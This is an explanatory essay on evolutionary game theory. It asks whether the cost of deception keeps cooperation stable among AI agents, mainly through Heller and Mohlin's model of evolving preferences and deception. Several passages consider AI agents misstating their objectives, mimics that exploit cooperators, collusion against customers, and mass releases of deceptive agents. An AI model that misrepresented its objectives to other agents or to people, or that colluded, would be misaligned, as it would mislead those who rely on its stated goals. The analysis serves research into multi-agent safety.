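# Does the cost of deception keep cooperation stable among AI agents that reason to different depths?

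## How cooperative preferences can survive selection

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviour spreads in a population whose members repeatedly interact and affect one another's success. In the 1990s economists began to apply it to preferences as well as behaviour. They asked whether an agent that actually prefers to cooperate can survive among selfish rivals, and found that the answer depends largely on whether others can tell what the agent prefers. A preference for cooperation can leave an agent better off when others can recognise it, but this advantage may disappear if the agent can misrepresent its preferences.

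The same problem could arise among AI agents, which are software systems that act for a person or a firm and sometimes deal with one another, because one agent may misstate its objectives to another. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, by the economists Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin (2019), presents the most directly relevant model, in which preferences evolve together with a costly ability to deceive others about them. Neither the model nor the economics behind it is about AI.

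### The game and its payoffs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, with no means of binding each other to a promise. The payoffs used throughout are these:

| Own action | Partner's action | Own payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |

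The numbers stand for fitness, the material payoff that determines which kinds of agent become more common. Cooperating lowers the cooperator's fitness by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. An agent therefore gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever its partner does, but two agents who both defect get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both cooperated.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions, one for each player, from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Mutual defection is the only one here. The efficient outcome is the pair of actions with the highest total fitness payoff. This is mutual cooperation, which yields 6 in total, against 4 when one player exploits the other and 2 when both defect. The deviation gain, g, measures how far a pair of actions is from being a Nash equilibrium. It is the most a player can gain by switching alone while everyone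 else keeps to the common action. It is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium, and for mutual cooperation it is 4 − 3 = 1.

When a large population plays this game in random pairs, with a share x always cooperating and the rest always defecting, a cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector earns 1 + 3x. Economists often model how the shares change with the replicator dynamic, in which a type's share grows in proportion to its fitness minus the population's average. The average here is 1 + 2x, so the cooperators' share changes at the rate x(3x − 1 − 2x), or −x(1 − x). It falls toward zero from any starting point short of full cooperation.

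Random pairing matters to that calculation. The economist Larry Samuelson analysed non-random pairing in a talk, *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics* (2004), using siblings who tend to inherit the same behaviour. In his simple example, a cooperator's chance of having a cooperative sibling is 50 percentage points higher than a defector's. Cooperation then spreads if its cost is less than half its benefit, as it is with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3. Heller and Mohlin deliberately rule out this effect by pairing agents uniformly at random, so any cooperation that survives in their model does not depend on cooperators being more likely to meet each other.

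In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the basic idea of evolutionary game theory, that a strategy is stable if newcomers who do something else cannot establish themselves. Neutral stability is a weaker condition that lets newcomers do as well as the existing population but no better. Formally, a common strategy s is neutrally stable if, for every newcomer strategy s′, the newcomers' average payoff in the mixed population is no higher than that of s whenever their share ε is small enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is neutrally stable but cooperation is not, because a few defectors among cooperators earn close to 4 while the cooperators earn close to 3.

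### Preferences that differ from fitness

So far, each agent has had a fixed action. The indirect evolutionary approach, which Heller and Mohlin trace to a 1992 paper by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari, instead gives agents subjective preferences. An agent acts on a utility function that may differ from its fitness. For example, it may dislike exploiting a partner even when doing so would increase its fitness. Agents choose rationally according to their preferences, and selection then acts on the fitness that results from their choices.

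Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, describes this as a process with two speeds. At the fast speed, the mix of preferences stays fixed while agents adjust their behaviour to one another until they reach an equilibrium. At the slow speed, the mix changes as agents whose preferences gave them higher fitness become more numerous. The separation makes the approach tractable because the modeller can work out how any given mix of agents would play before working out which agents become more common.

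Newcomers with unfamiliar preferences may change how others play against them, so judging whether a population is stable takes more than comparing one fixed action with another. Heller and Mohlin call a population stable, or formally a "neutrally stable configuration", if all the existing types earn the same fitness and no small group of newcomers earns more once everyone has adjusted. Existing members keep treating one another as before, but the population is unstable if newcomers earn more in even one of the equilibria that the two groups might reach.

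### A visible taste as a commitment

Suppose most agents, called materialists, want only fitness. A few, called reciprocators, also dislike exploiting a cooperator, so defecting on one is worth 2 to them instead of 4. Their other utilities match the payoffs in the table. A reciprocator therefore prefers to cooperate with a partner who cooperates (3 against 2) and to defect against a partner who defects (1 against 0). Suppose also that all agents can see each other's preferences.

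When a reciprocator meets a materialist, it can see that the materialist will defect whatever the reciprocator does, so it defects too and both earn 1. When two reciprocators meet, each can see that the other would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Mutual cooperation is then a Nash equilibrium under their preferences, though not under fitness payoffs, and they earn 3 each if they settle on it. If reciprocators make up a share x of the population, their average fitness is 1 + 2x and the materialists' is 1, so reciprocators do better at any share above zero.

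The reciprocator benefits because its taste for cooperation is conditional and visible to others, not because it is generous. An agent that cooperated with everybody would earn 0 from every materialist, even if its kindness were visible. A materialist might promise to return cooperation, but once its partner cooperates, it does better by defecting, and a partner who can see its preferences knows this. A reciprocator would not want to break that promise, so its preferences commit it to returning cooperation as a contract would.

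Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, attribute the underlying idea to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work on the value of commitment, and separate two effects of such a disposition. The direct effect comes through the agent's own actions and can only lower its fitness, since the agent is no longer maximising fitness. The indirect effect comes through the actions of others, who respond to the disposition they see. When two reciprocators meet, each gives up 1 by not defecting, which is the direct effect, and receives 3 because the other cooperates, which is the indirect effect.

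In a companion paper, the same three economists found that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions, some degree of distortion benefits the player who has it. This result does not favor kindness in particular. The dispositions they and others have studied include spite, envy and overconfidence, any of which may benefit a player if it makes opponents give way. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, studied a harsher form of reciprocity, in which agents retaliate when harmed even though it is too late to prevent the damage. He found that agents with such incentives had more reproductive success. Commitment of this kind leads to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma because in that game a player benefits from getting its partner to cooperate.

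Full stability also requires holding up against newcomers with any preferences, not just materialists. If a newcomer likes to do the opposite of what its partner does, its only equilibrium with the reciprocator described above has both of them randomising. With suitable preferences, the newcomer can defect half the time while the reciprocator nearly always cooperates, which earns the newcomer almost 3.5. To prevent this, the reciprocator must be willing to cooperate only with a partner that is certain to cooperate. No newcomer can then earn more than 3 against it. A population of visible cooperators can therefore be safe, but only if its members defect at the slightest doubt about their partners.

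### The secret handshake

Reciprocators have an advantage over materialists because they recognise each other. Arthur Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) had already made a simpler argument based on recognition, in which agents have no preferences to inspect and can observe only a signal.

Robson's basic case is a game in which two players gain by making the same choice. For example, they might each earn 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. If everyone in a population chooses B, a few newcomers who always choose A will nearly always meet a B player and earn nothing, so A cannot spread. In Robson's "secret handshake", the newcomers instead carry a signal that doesn't reduce their earnings, and they look for it in whoever they meet. They choose A if the other player has the signal and B otherwise. When they make up a share ε of the population,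 they earn 1 + ε on average while the others earn 1, so they spread.

Heller and Mohlin report two ways the handshake can fail, both raised in the later literature. If the existing population already uses every available signal, the newcomers have none left to recognise each other by. The population may also respond to an unfamiliar signal with an action that hurts whoever sent it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma there is a more basic obstacle. Handshaking newcomers can certainly invade a population of defectors, since at a share h they earn 1 + 2h and the defectors earn 1. But choosing A in the coordination game is safe once everyone does it, because nobody gains by switching to B, whereas mutual cooperation always leaves 1 to be gained by defecting. An impostor that gives the handshake and then defects earns 1 + 3h when impostors are rare. Robson accordingly concluded that in the one-shot Prisoner's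 Dilemma the better outcome could come about temporarily but not permanently. (He was much more hopeful about the repeated game, where he thought the argument made cooperation all but inevitable.)

In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) made the signal costly and studied what happens after impostors arrive. The impostors destroy the cooperation they exploit, and the population returns to defecting. Newcomers with a different handshake, which the impostors do not know, can then start cooperating again. Play cycles between cooperation and defection, and Wiseman and Yilankaya calculated that as mutations become very rare, cooperation occurs half the time on average. The abstract of the journal version (2001), published under the same title, makes the weaker claim that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time.

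Their simulations with more frequent mutation produced some long spells of cooperation. As expected, these were more likely when mutual cooperation paid much better than mutual defection and when the gain from defecting alone was small. In some cases, though, raising the reward for defecting alone increased the amount of cooperation. So even in a model this simple, the temptation to defect doesn't reliably predict how much defection there will be over time. It does predict whether cooperation can ever become stable, which is impossible when g is above zero and the handshake can be imitated.

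### What changes when preferences are hidden

Preferences can serve as the signal in a handshake if others can see them. In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) applied the indirect evolutionary approach to general two-player games and varied observability, p, which is the probability that an agent who is not deceived sees its opponent's type. Their model has no deception, and a type is a set of preferences. Their two benchmark results are for p = 0 and p = 1, though the paper also covers intermediate values.

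With p = 1, when everyone sees everyone's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, because newcomers can use the handshake against any population whose members play inefficiently with one another. The newcomers can have preferences that make them willing to match the existing members' play when they meet them, and to play efficiently among themselves. They lose nothing when they meet existing members and gain when they meet each other. Defection by everyone in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore unstable when preferences are visible. This result doesn't establish whether a given efficient outcome is stable.

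When p = 0, no agent can see another's preferences, and a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in fitness terms. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection. Reciprocators who can't tell whom they are facing will still cooperate, by their own utilities, if they think the chance y of meeting a cooperator is above one half, because 3y then exceeds 2y + (1 − y). If they make up more than half of the population and always cooperate, a reciprocator earns 3x and a materialist earns 1 + 3x, as when the agents had fixed actions. Materialists therefore spread until reciprocators fall to half of the population. Below that share, reciprocators also prefer to defect.

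Samuelson gives the general reason. Unusual preferences can raise an agent's fitness only if they lead others to behave differently towards it. If preferences are hidden, every agent faces the same spread of behaviour from its opponents, so the agents that respond in the way that maximises fitness must do best. Unusual preferences then still lower fitness directly, but no longer have an indirect effect through how others behave.

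The p = 0 result, which assumes hidden preferences, has one serious exception, which arises when agents can hold false beliefs about how others play. Dekel and colleagues assume that agents hold correct beliefs about the population's play, even when they cannot see an opponent's preferences. Gamba lets agents keep false beliefs as long as their own experience does not contradict them. The game is a short version of the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns either to stop and take a modest payoff or to pass and let the total grow. Selfish players who expect others to stop early will stop at once, so they never learn that many others would have passed. Altruists, who care about the joint payoff, pass every time. With Gamba's payoffs, once altruists make up over a quarter of the population, they earn more than the selfish players, even though nobody can see anyone's preferences. This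 is a fragile basis for cooperation because it depends on the selfish players never experimenting or sharing what they have learned.

### Mimics

Together, the two benchmarks make cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma depend on whether agents can see each other's preferences, which gives a selfish agent good reason to disguise its own. A mimic shows the outward signs of a cooperator and then defects. Against a reciprocator that mistakes it for another reciprocator, it earns 4, where a real reciprocator would earn 3. This lead of 1 is the deviation gain g, and it stays the same however common mimics become, as long as the reciprocators are still fooled. Mimicry in effect turns a population with visible preferences back into one with hidden preferences.

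Samuelson thought mimicry was the main difficulty with the whole approach. In any equilibrium where preferences depart from fitness, he argued, an agent would gain by appearing to hold those preferences while actually having material ones. He wrote in 2001, in a passage that Gamba quotes, that the challenge could be met only by letting the model itself determine how observable preferences are. Ten years later, he and Robson made the same point about the signs people use to read one another, such as a tightening of the lips. Those signs evolved, and so did their connection with real feeling. "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible," they wrote, and they pointed to the many animals that rely on it to survive.

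It would be just as arbitrary to assume that mimicry is free and always works. Keeping up the pretence may lower a mimic's payoff, and if it loses more than the 1 it gains by defecting, it does worse than the agents it imitates. Heller and Mohlin treat the ability to conceal preferences as a trait that evolves and carries a cost. In their model, an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from defecting does not exceed the effective cost of deception.

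Hartvigsen (2026) also let honesty evolve, in a simulated Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid. Each individual has some probability of telling the truth about its last move, so a defector can pass itself off as a cooperator. Mixed populations with a truth-telling probability of at least 0.75 moved towards honest cooperation. The individuals misreport past actions, not preferences, and have fixed places on the grid, so the threshold does not carry over to randomly matched strangers.

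### Reading the terms for AI agents

Applying any of this to AI agents is an inference that depends on what the terms are taken to mean. "Evolution" is the easiest to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* notes that it can mean cultural change in beliefs and norms, and Heller and Mohlin allow for a population in which agents copy the types of successful members. Fitness for an AI agent would be whatever gets it kept, copied or imitated, as when an operator renews it or a developer trains the next version on its records. A type in Heller and Mohlin's model consists of an agent's subjective preferences and its cognitive level, a whole number for its depth of reasoning. A higher level costs more and can deceive lower ones. The preferences might correspond to the objectives an AI agent actually pursues as a result of its training and instructions, whether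 or not it states them accurately. Depth of reasoning might correspond to how far the agent works out what its counterpart believes and will do, and its cost to the computation this uses or to the other skills that training neglects in its favour. The match for depth of reasoning is the loosest, because Heller and Mohlin use a single number for the ability to deceive and the ability to see through deception. Their reason is that in people both draw on the same general capacity, but an AI developer could train a system to be good at one and poor at the other.

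## The view that costly deception protects cooperation

In Heller and Mohlin's model, the cost of being able to deceive can cancel a mimic's advantage over the cooperators it imitates, and so keep cooperation stable. If the same held for AI agents, developers and operators could protect cooperation by making deception more costly or less reliable. Applying the result to AI agents is an inference, and its strength depends on how the theorem works.

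### How a match works

Each agent has a type, written (u, n). Its subjective preferences, u, can be any utility function over the two players' actions, so an agent may enjoy losing or not care about the outcome. Its cognitive level, n, is a positive whole number and carries a fitness cost, k(n). This cost is zero at level 1 and rises with each level without limit, so beyond some level it exceeds any possible winnings. The cost is for the ability to deceive, so an agent bears it even if it never deceives.

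An agent of level n deceives one of level n′ with probability q(n, n′), which is above zero only if n is higher than n′. Agents of the same level therefore never deceive each other. Heller and Mohlin note that their main results would still hold if lower-level agents could deceive higher-level ones with a small enough probability.

A successful deceiver sees its victim's preferences, hides its own, and chooses which action the victim expects from it. The victim then plays its best reply to that false expectation. The deceiver can induce any action that is a best reply to some belief, but no other. It gets the outcome it likes most within that limit, which is called a deception equilibrium. A deceiver that wants only fitness can therefore exploit a reciprocator as a mimic does, but it gains nothing from its skill against an agent that prefers to defect whatever its partner does.

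In all other matches, the two agents see each other's preferences perfectly and play a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by those preferences. An agent's fitness is its average payoff over all its matches, minus k(n).

This is a very strong form of deception, because a victim will believe its partner is about to do something that no agent in the population has ever done. Heller and Mohlin justify this assumption by supposing that every deceiver tells a different story, so nobody sees enough similar stories to learn which are false. A deceiver also knows before it acts whether the deception has worked, so a failed attempt brings no extra loss. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that their stable states would remain stable if deception were weaker.

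A referee pointed out that the same mathematics could describe social rank, where the winner of a struggle dictates what the loser does. The results therefore apply to any costly power over another agent's choice, including lying.

### The gain and the cost

The deviation gain of an action a is g(a) = max π(a′, a) − π(a, a), where π(a′, a) is the fitness payoff from playing a′ against a, and the maximum is over all actions a′.

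The effective cost of deception is c = min k(n)/q(n, 1), where the minimum is over all levels n ≥ 2. The cost k(n) is divided by the success rate q(n, 1) because a deceiver always incurs the cost but gains the extra g only when it succeeds. Its net advantage among level-1 cooperators is q(n, 1) × g − k(n), which is positive exactly when g is greater than k(n)/q(n, 1). The definition uses the lowest of these ratios because a newcomer may have any level. It covers only level-1 victims because, as the proofs show, a stable population in these games contains no others.

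Efficiency in the model leaves out cognitive costs and the interests of anyone outside the match, so two sellers who keep prices high at their customers' expense may be playing efficiently. If the theorem did carry over to AI agents, it would apply to collusion as well as to cooperation that people want.

### Why only efficient play can last

The main claim of Theorem 1 is that, in a stable population, any type with the highest cognitive level must play efficiently when it meets its own kind. Otherwise newcomers of the same level, who have the same cognitive cost, could use the secret handshake to earn more than it does.

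In their proof, Heller and Mohlin make these newcomers indifferent between all their own actions. Any action is then a best reply, so the newcomers can copy the highest type's behaviour towards everyone already in the population and still play efficiently among themselves.

The two defences against a handshake, using up every signal and punishing unfamiliar ones, both fail in this model. The signals can't be used up because newcomers signal with their preferences, and there are infinitely many possible preferences but only finitely many types in the population. Punishment is not guaranteed because the existing agents care only about actions, so if a newcomer acts exactly like a familiar type, the usual response to that type is still a best reply. The existing agents might have other best replies that would hurt the newcomer, but a population is unstable if newcomers do better in even one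 of the possible equilibria.

Theorem 1 also shows that a highest type must get the most fitness it can whenever it deceives a lower type, and that no lower type can earn more than the efficient payoff against a highest type. Otherwise, newcomers of the highest level could do better than the existing highest type.

Theorem 2 extends efficient play to the whole population. In a stable state of a generic game, every type plays the efficient action in every match, even when one agent has deceived the other. A game is generic if no two pairs of actions give a player the same payoff or the two players the same total. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is generic, and a game with randomly drawn payoffs is generic with probability one.

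The proof first shows that each type must play efficiently with itself. This step uses another handshake, but indifferent newcomers would no longer be safe, because higher-level agents could trick them into actions that the type they are copying would never take. Heller and Mohlin therefore give the newcomers that type's preferences, changed just enough to make efficient play among the newcomers an equilibrium.

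Suppose next that two types cooperate with their own kind and defect against each other. When each makes up half of the population, both earn 2. If one grows to 51 per cent, it earns 2.02 and the other earns 1.98, so it keeps growing. The even split is unstable because each type earns more against its own kind than against the other.

The same argument rules out a lasting mix of deceivers and victims in this game. Suppose deceivers always succeed against level-1 cooperators and cooperate with each other, but their ability to deceive reduces their payoff by 2. When the two types have equal shares, both earn 1.5. If the deceivers' share rises to 60 per cent, they earn 1.4 and the cooperators earn 1.2. Both earn less than before, but the deceivers now earn more than the cooperators and will continue to spread. The only remaining case, in which a lower type earns more than the efficient payoff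 against a higher type, contradicts Theorem 1.

Some games have no efficient outcome in which both players take the same action, as when one must sell and the other must buy. These games have no stable state. Heller and Mohlin avoid this problem by assigning the roles at random before play, so that a single plan, such as "sell if you are the seller, buy if you are the buyer", counts as the common action.

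### When a stable state exists

Theorem 2 describes what a stable state must look like but doesn't show that one exists. Corollary 2 gives the condition for one to exist in games with a punishment action, meaning an action that keeps the partner below the efficient payoff whatever the partner does. Defection is a punishment action in the Prisoner's Dilemma because a player facing a defector earns at most 1. Other examples are charging nothing in a price war, flooding a market, contributing nothing to a shared project and insisting on the whole surplus in a negotiation.

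If a generic game has a punishment action, a stable state exists if and only if the efficient outcome has both players taking the same action and g is at most c. Everyone in that state plays the efficient action and has cognitive level 1. The level is low because everyone earns the same from the game when they all take the same action, so a higher level would only reduce an agent's net payoff. A newcomer with a lower level and a firm preference for the common action would do better than that agent.

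To see why g can't exceed c, suppose it does. Then k(n)/q(n, 1) is below g for some level n. Newcomers of that level who are indifferent between all outcomes can defect when they succeed in deceiving a cooperator and cooperate otherwise. They earn 3 + q(n, 1) × g − k(n) against the cooperators, which is more than 3, so they invade.

Heller and Mohlin show that cooperation is stable when g is small enough by constructing a population that resists every kind of newcomer. All its members have level 1 and the same preferences. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they get a utility of 1 when both players defect and 0 from every other outcome. They are therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting when their partner is certain to cooperate, and in that case they cooperate. If there is any chance that the partner will defect, they strictly prefer to defect.

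A level-1 newcomer cannot deceive these agents. It earns at most 3 if it always cooperates with them and at most 1 if it sometimes defects. A higher-level newcomer earns at most 4 when it deceives them and at most 3 when it fails. Its fitness against them is therefore at most 3 + q(n, 1) × g − k(n), which is no more than 3 if g is at most c.

The punishment action limits newcomers who fail to deceive or never try. In a game without one, a newcomer might earn more than the efficient payoff even though the existing agents could see exactly what it was. Heller and Mohlin say that such games may need their own construction, and possibly a stricter condition than g ≤ c.

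By their own preferences, the agents that make cooperation stable never do worse by defecting than by cooperating, and they sometimes do better. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium between them, and they avoid it only because the definition of stability assumes that existing members keep treating each other as before. Giving them a real preference for cooperation can't fix this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a newcomer could then exploit their willingness to tolerate a small risk of defection. The theorem therefore gives little support to the idea that training AI agents to value cooperation would be enough to make it stable.

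The published condition also has a small problem. It includes the case where g equals c, which the definition of stability appears to exclude. In that case, the deceivers with the lowest cognitive cost do exactly as well against cooperators as cooperators do against each other. But a cooperator that meets a deceiver loses 3q(n, 1) on average, while a deceiver that meets another deceiver loses only its cognitive cost, which is q(n, 1) in this game. The deceivers therefore do slightly better overall. This hardly matters in practice, because a real cost would almost never exactly equal the gain.

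### A worked example

Suppose the cognitive costs and success rates are as follows. The last two columns give a deceiver's fitness when it is rare and everyone else is a level-1 cooperator earning 3.

| Level | Cost | Success rate against level 1 | Cost divided by success rate | Deceiver's fitness | Deceiver's fitness if costs halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
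| 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.25 |

The lowest ratio is 1.2. Levels above 4 cost more than 1.5 and their success rate can't exceed 1, so their ratios are above 1.5. Since c = 1.2 is greater than g = 1, cooperation is stable. A level-2 deceiver gains an average of 0.5 from deceiving, loses 0.6 to the cost of the ability, and ends up with 2.9.

If all the costs halve, c falls to 0.6 and the same deceiver earns 3.2, so it can invade. Levels 3 and 4 can invade too. Level 3 earns the most, although level 2 has the lowest ratio, because c indicates whether any deceiver can profit but not which one profits most.

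Much smaller changes would also make cooperation unstable. It would be enough for costs to fall by more than a sixth, or for level 2's success rate to rise from 0.5 to above 0.6. The condition also fails if all the payoffs double, raising g to 2, while the cost of deception stays the same. If AI agents fit the model, the same agents might cooperate stably in small transactions but not in large ones.

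Stability also means only that small groups of newcomers fail. Under the original costs, with c = 1.2, level-2 deceivers who make up a share y of the population and cooperate with one another earn 2.9 − 0.5y, while the cooperators earn 3 − 1.5y. The deceivers earn more once they exceed 10 per cent of the population, because each additional deceiver hurts the cooperators more than it hurts the other deceivers. In biological evolution a new type usually starts out rare, but a software developer can release thousands of copies of an agent at once. For AI agents, the size of this threshold could therefore matter as much as whether the condition holds.

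### What the cost condition decides

Under the theorem, cooperation is stable when the cost of deception is high. When the cost is low, no state is stable and the population keeps changing. Even defection isn't stable with c at 0.6, because newcomers can still use the secret handshake to invade a population of defectors.

The cost condition therefore determines whether a stable state exists. Any such state is efficient by the handshake argument, which relies on agents of the same level seeing each other's preferences. If the efficient outcome is already a Nash equilibrium, as when two players both gain by making the same choice, g is zero and the outcome is stable whatever the cost of deception.

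In the stable state, every agent reasons at the lowest level. The cost of deception protects cooperation by making it unprofitable for deceivers to enter the population, not by keeping deep reasoners already in it honest. Different levels can coexist in some other games, but Corollary 2 does not describe those populations. If AI agents of clearly different depths were found cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, their cooperation would need another explanation.

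### What the result assumes

The result depends on several assumptions that may not hold for AI agents:

- An agent that is not deceived sees its partner's preferences perfectly. Heller and Mohlin found that in the Prisoner's Dilemma even a small departure from this leaves no stable state, however costly deception is.
- One number measures both the ability to deceive and the ability to resist deception, and agents with the same number never fool each other.
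- A higher cognitive level always costs fitness overall. Any benefit it brings outside the game is too small to cancel the cost.
- Agents meet at random and play once. They have no records of past behaviour, no choice of partner and no outside enforcement.
- Types that earn more become more common, and behaviour settles into an equilibrium before the mix of types changes. The population is very large, and newcomers arrive in small groups with any preferences whatever.
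- Agents have preferences about actions only, and do not care who or what their partner is.
- Apart from cognitive level, no feature of an agent costs it any fitness. An agent with complicated preferences pays no more than one that always does the same thing.

In an appendix, Heller and Mohlin let preferences depend on the partner's type as well. Agents can then cooperate with their own type and punish others just for being a different type. This defeats the secret handshake, because copying the population's behaviour no longer protects a newcomer.

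With such preferences, an inefficient outcome can be stable. Any equilibrium in which both players take the same definite action is stable, however small the cost of deception, if it gives them more than the minmax value, which is the lowest payoff an opponent can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In a stable state with a single common action, all agents still have the same level, though it may now be above 1. The cost condition still applies in a modified form: if that level is n, the gain from deviating must not exceed the smallest value of (k(m) − k(n))/q(m, n) over the higher levels m. Stability is therefore linked to efficiency only when agents do not discriminate between partners, but the cost of deception limits the gain from deviating in either case.

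### If complicated strategies cost more

DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2023), of the Center on Long-Term Risk, raise a separate objection to the assumption that complicated preferences do not reduce fitness. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, they argue that the secret handshake is a complicated strategy, because an agent using it has to recognise its own kind, copy everyone else and switch between the two. If this complexity reduces fitness at all, a small group of agents using the handshake may be unable to invade an inefficient population.

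In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, suppose handshakers incur a complexity cost d that plain defectors avoid. When handshakers make up a share h of the population, they earn 1 + 2h − d and defectors earn 1, so handshakers do better only if h is greater than d/2. Because stability is defined against arbitrarily small groups, any positive d makes defection stable against handshakers.

DiGiovanni and colleagues used a different game, in which each player chooses a number that can help or harm the other player. Player i's payoff is aᵢ(κaⱼ + m − aᵢ), where aᵢ and aⱼ are the two players' choices, m is a positive constant and κ measures the effect of the other player's choice. The researchers compared agents that always choose the same number with "rational" agents, which choose the reply that best satisfies their preferences. A rational agent values its own payoff plus α times its partner's,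 where α is positive if the agent is altruistic and negative if it is spiteful. Its partner can see α.

If only rational agents are allowed, selection favours α = κ/(2 − κ). With m = 1 and κ = 0.5, α is 1/3 and each player earns about 0.47. Selfish players would earn 0.44 each, and the most both could earn is 0.5 each. With κ = −0.5, selection favours spite (α = −0.2), and both players earn slightly less than selfish players would.

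Allowing fixed choices changes the result. Without complexity costs, DiGiovanni and colleagues found that a population of these altruistic or spiteful agents is neutrally stable, but so is a population that always makes the choice selfish players would make in equilibrium. If computing a best reply has any complexity cost, only the fixed selfish choice is stable. When they added handshakers with a still higher complexity cost, the fixed selfish choice remained stable even though it was inefficient.

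The same logic is a problem for the cooperative state in Corollary 2 as well as for the claim that inefficient states are unstable. The cooperators in that state check their partners and punish any that might defect. If checking reduces an agent's payoff by d, these cooperators earn 3 − d, while an agent that cooperates with everyone without checking can earn 3 among them, so it spreads. Defectors can then exploit the unconditional cooperators. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, a small cost of complexity therefore helps defection both by keeping handshakers out and by favouring cooperators that don't check their partners.

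Such a cost does not eliminate conditional cooperators in every model. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) analyses reciprocators who can punish defectors and who pay a small cost for following conditional rules. In a population of only reciprocators and defectors, a small enough cost lowers the stable share of reciprocators without eliminating them. That calculation leaves out unconditional cooperators, who would avoid the cost, so it doesn't test the weakness just described.

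Complexity costs can also favour efficiency. Heller and Mohlin note that Karl Wärneryd, in a 1998 paper on signalling, used them to get round the ways a population can block a handshake. Much depends on whose strategy is more complicated, because a population that always does the same thing can defend itself at a lower complexity cost than one that has to interpret many signals.

The outcome changes again when agents play more than one game. An agent that relies on fixed choices may need a different one for each game, whereas a rational agent can apply the same preferences to all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents that divided their time between two versions of their game, and penalized agents for each separate choice or preference they carried. When this penalty was high enough, the populations usually settled on rational agents that preferred either a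 higher or a lower payoff for their partner.

With one helpful game (κ = 0.5) and one harmful game (κ = −0.5), a charge of 0.0015 was enough for every mix they tested. This is less than 1 per cent of what an agent earns in either game, but 150 times the simulation's charge for rational calculation. They acknowledge that the ratio might look unrealistic, but argue that an agent develops the ability to calculate only once, while it has to learn a new rule of thumb for each situation and recognise when to use it.

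Rational agents produced total payoffs that were the highest at any charge tested when the harmful game took up half of their time or less, but nearly the lowest when it took up 90 per cent. At intermediate charges, populations usually alternated between selfish rational agents and agents with fixed choices. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect that a large enough complexity cost would also block the secret handshake when agents play many games, but they did not simulate this.

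DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that their results might help predict the preferences of AI agents trained together by reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards. Developers often penalise complexity in such training, and some researchers argue that neural networks favour simple functions even without a penalty. But the model assumes that agents can see each other's preferences, and DiGiovanni and colleagues recognise that agents often have reason to misrepresent them. Their model penalises complicated strategies but leaves out deception, which Heller and Mohlin model without that penalty.

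The theorem's limit on cooperation withstands the objection best. If a deceiver can gain more from a population of cooperators than the cost of the ability to deceive, including the cost of any extra complexity in its strategy, cooperation is not stable. This follows from comparing the deceiver's payoff with the cooperators' and does not depend on the secret handshake. The claim that only efficient outcomes can be stable is weaker, because it requires newcomers to recognize one another at no cost.

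The size of the entering group could again be decisive for AI agents. If using the handshake lowers a player's payoff by 0.1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, newcomers who use it can displace defectors once they make up more than 5 per cent of the population. A developer could pass that threshold by releasing enough copies of a cooperative agent together. Releasing enough deceptive agents together could likewise break up cooperation that is stable against small groups.

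## The view that visible preferences do the work

The most serious theoretical objection to relying on the cost condition is that visible preferences keep cooperation stable, and the cost of deception matters only because deception would hide them. This objection comes from an extension in which Heller and Mohlin relax the assumption that undeceived agents always see each other's preferences.

### When agents sometimes see nothing

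In this extension, Heller and Mohlin change only the matches without deception. Each agent now sees its partner's type with probability p and otherwise gets an uninformative signal. These observations are private, so neither agent knows whether the other has seen its type. When p is 1, this is the original model. The model of Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya corresponds to the case where deception costs too much for anyone to use.

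The extension has two negative results for efficient outcomes that are not Nash equilibria, such as cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In games like that one, no stable state can produce such an outcome at any p below 1, even 0.99, however large the effective cost of deception is. In every other game, such an outcome is unstable if it consists of everyone always taking the same action.

A proof of this has to rule out every possible population. The two kinds of cooperator from earlier sections are only examples, but the running payoffs are enough to show why each one fails. The calculations assume that one agent's chance of seeing its partner does not depend on whether the partner sees it.

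The strict cooperators that made cooperation stable under the cost condition get a utility of 1 from mutual defection and 0 from everything else. Suppose defectors join them and make up a small share ε of the population. A strict cooperator that can't see its opponent's preferences faces a defector with probability ε. It expects a utility of ε from defecting and 0 from cooperating, so it defects.

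Defection then spreads to matches in which a strict cooperator does recognise another. Its partner fails to recognise it in return with probability 1 − p, and then defects. Even when that probability is small, defecting is the better choice for the strict cooperator. Everyone ends up defecting and earning 1 instead of 3, so the defectors earn no more than the others. Existing members can go on treating each other as before when p is 1, because they can always tell their own kind from newcomers, but their own preferences prevent this when p is lower.

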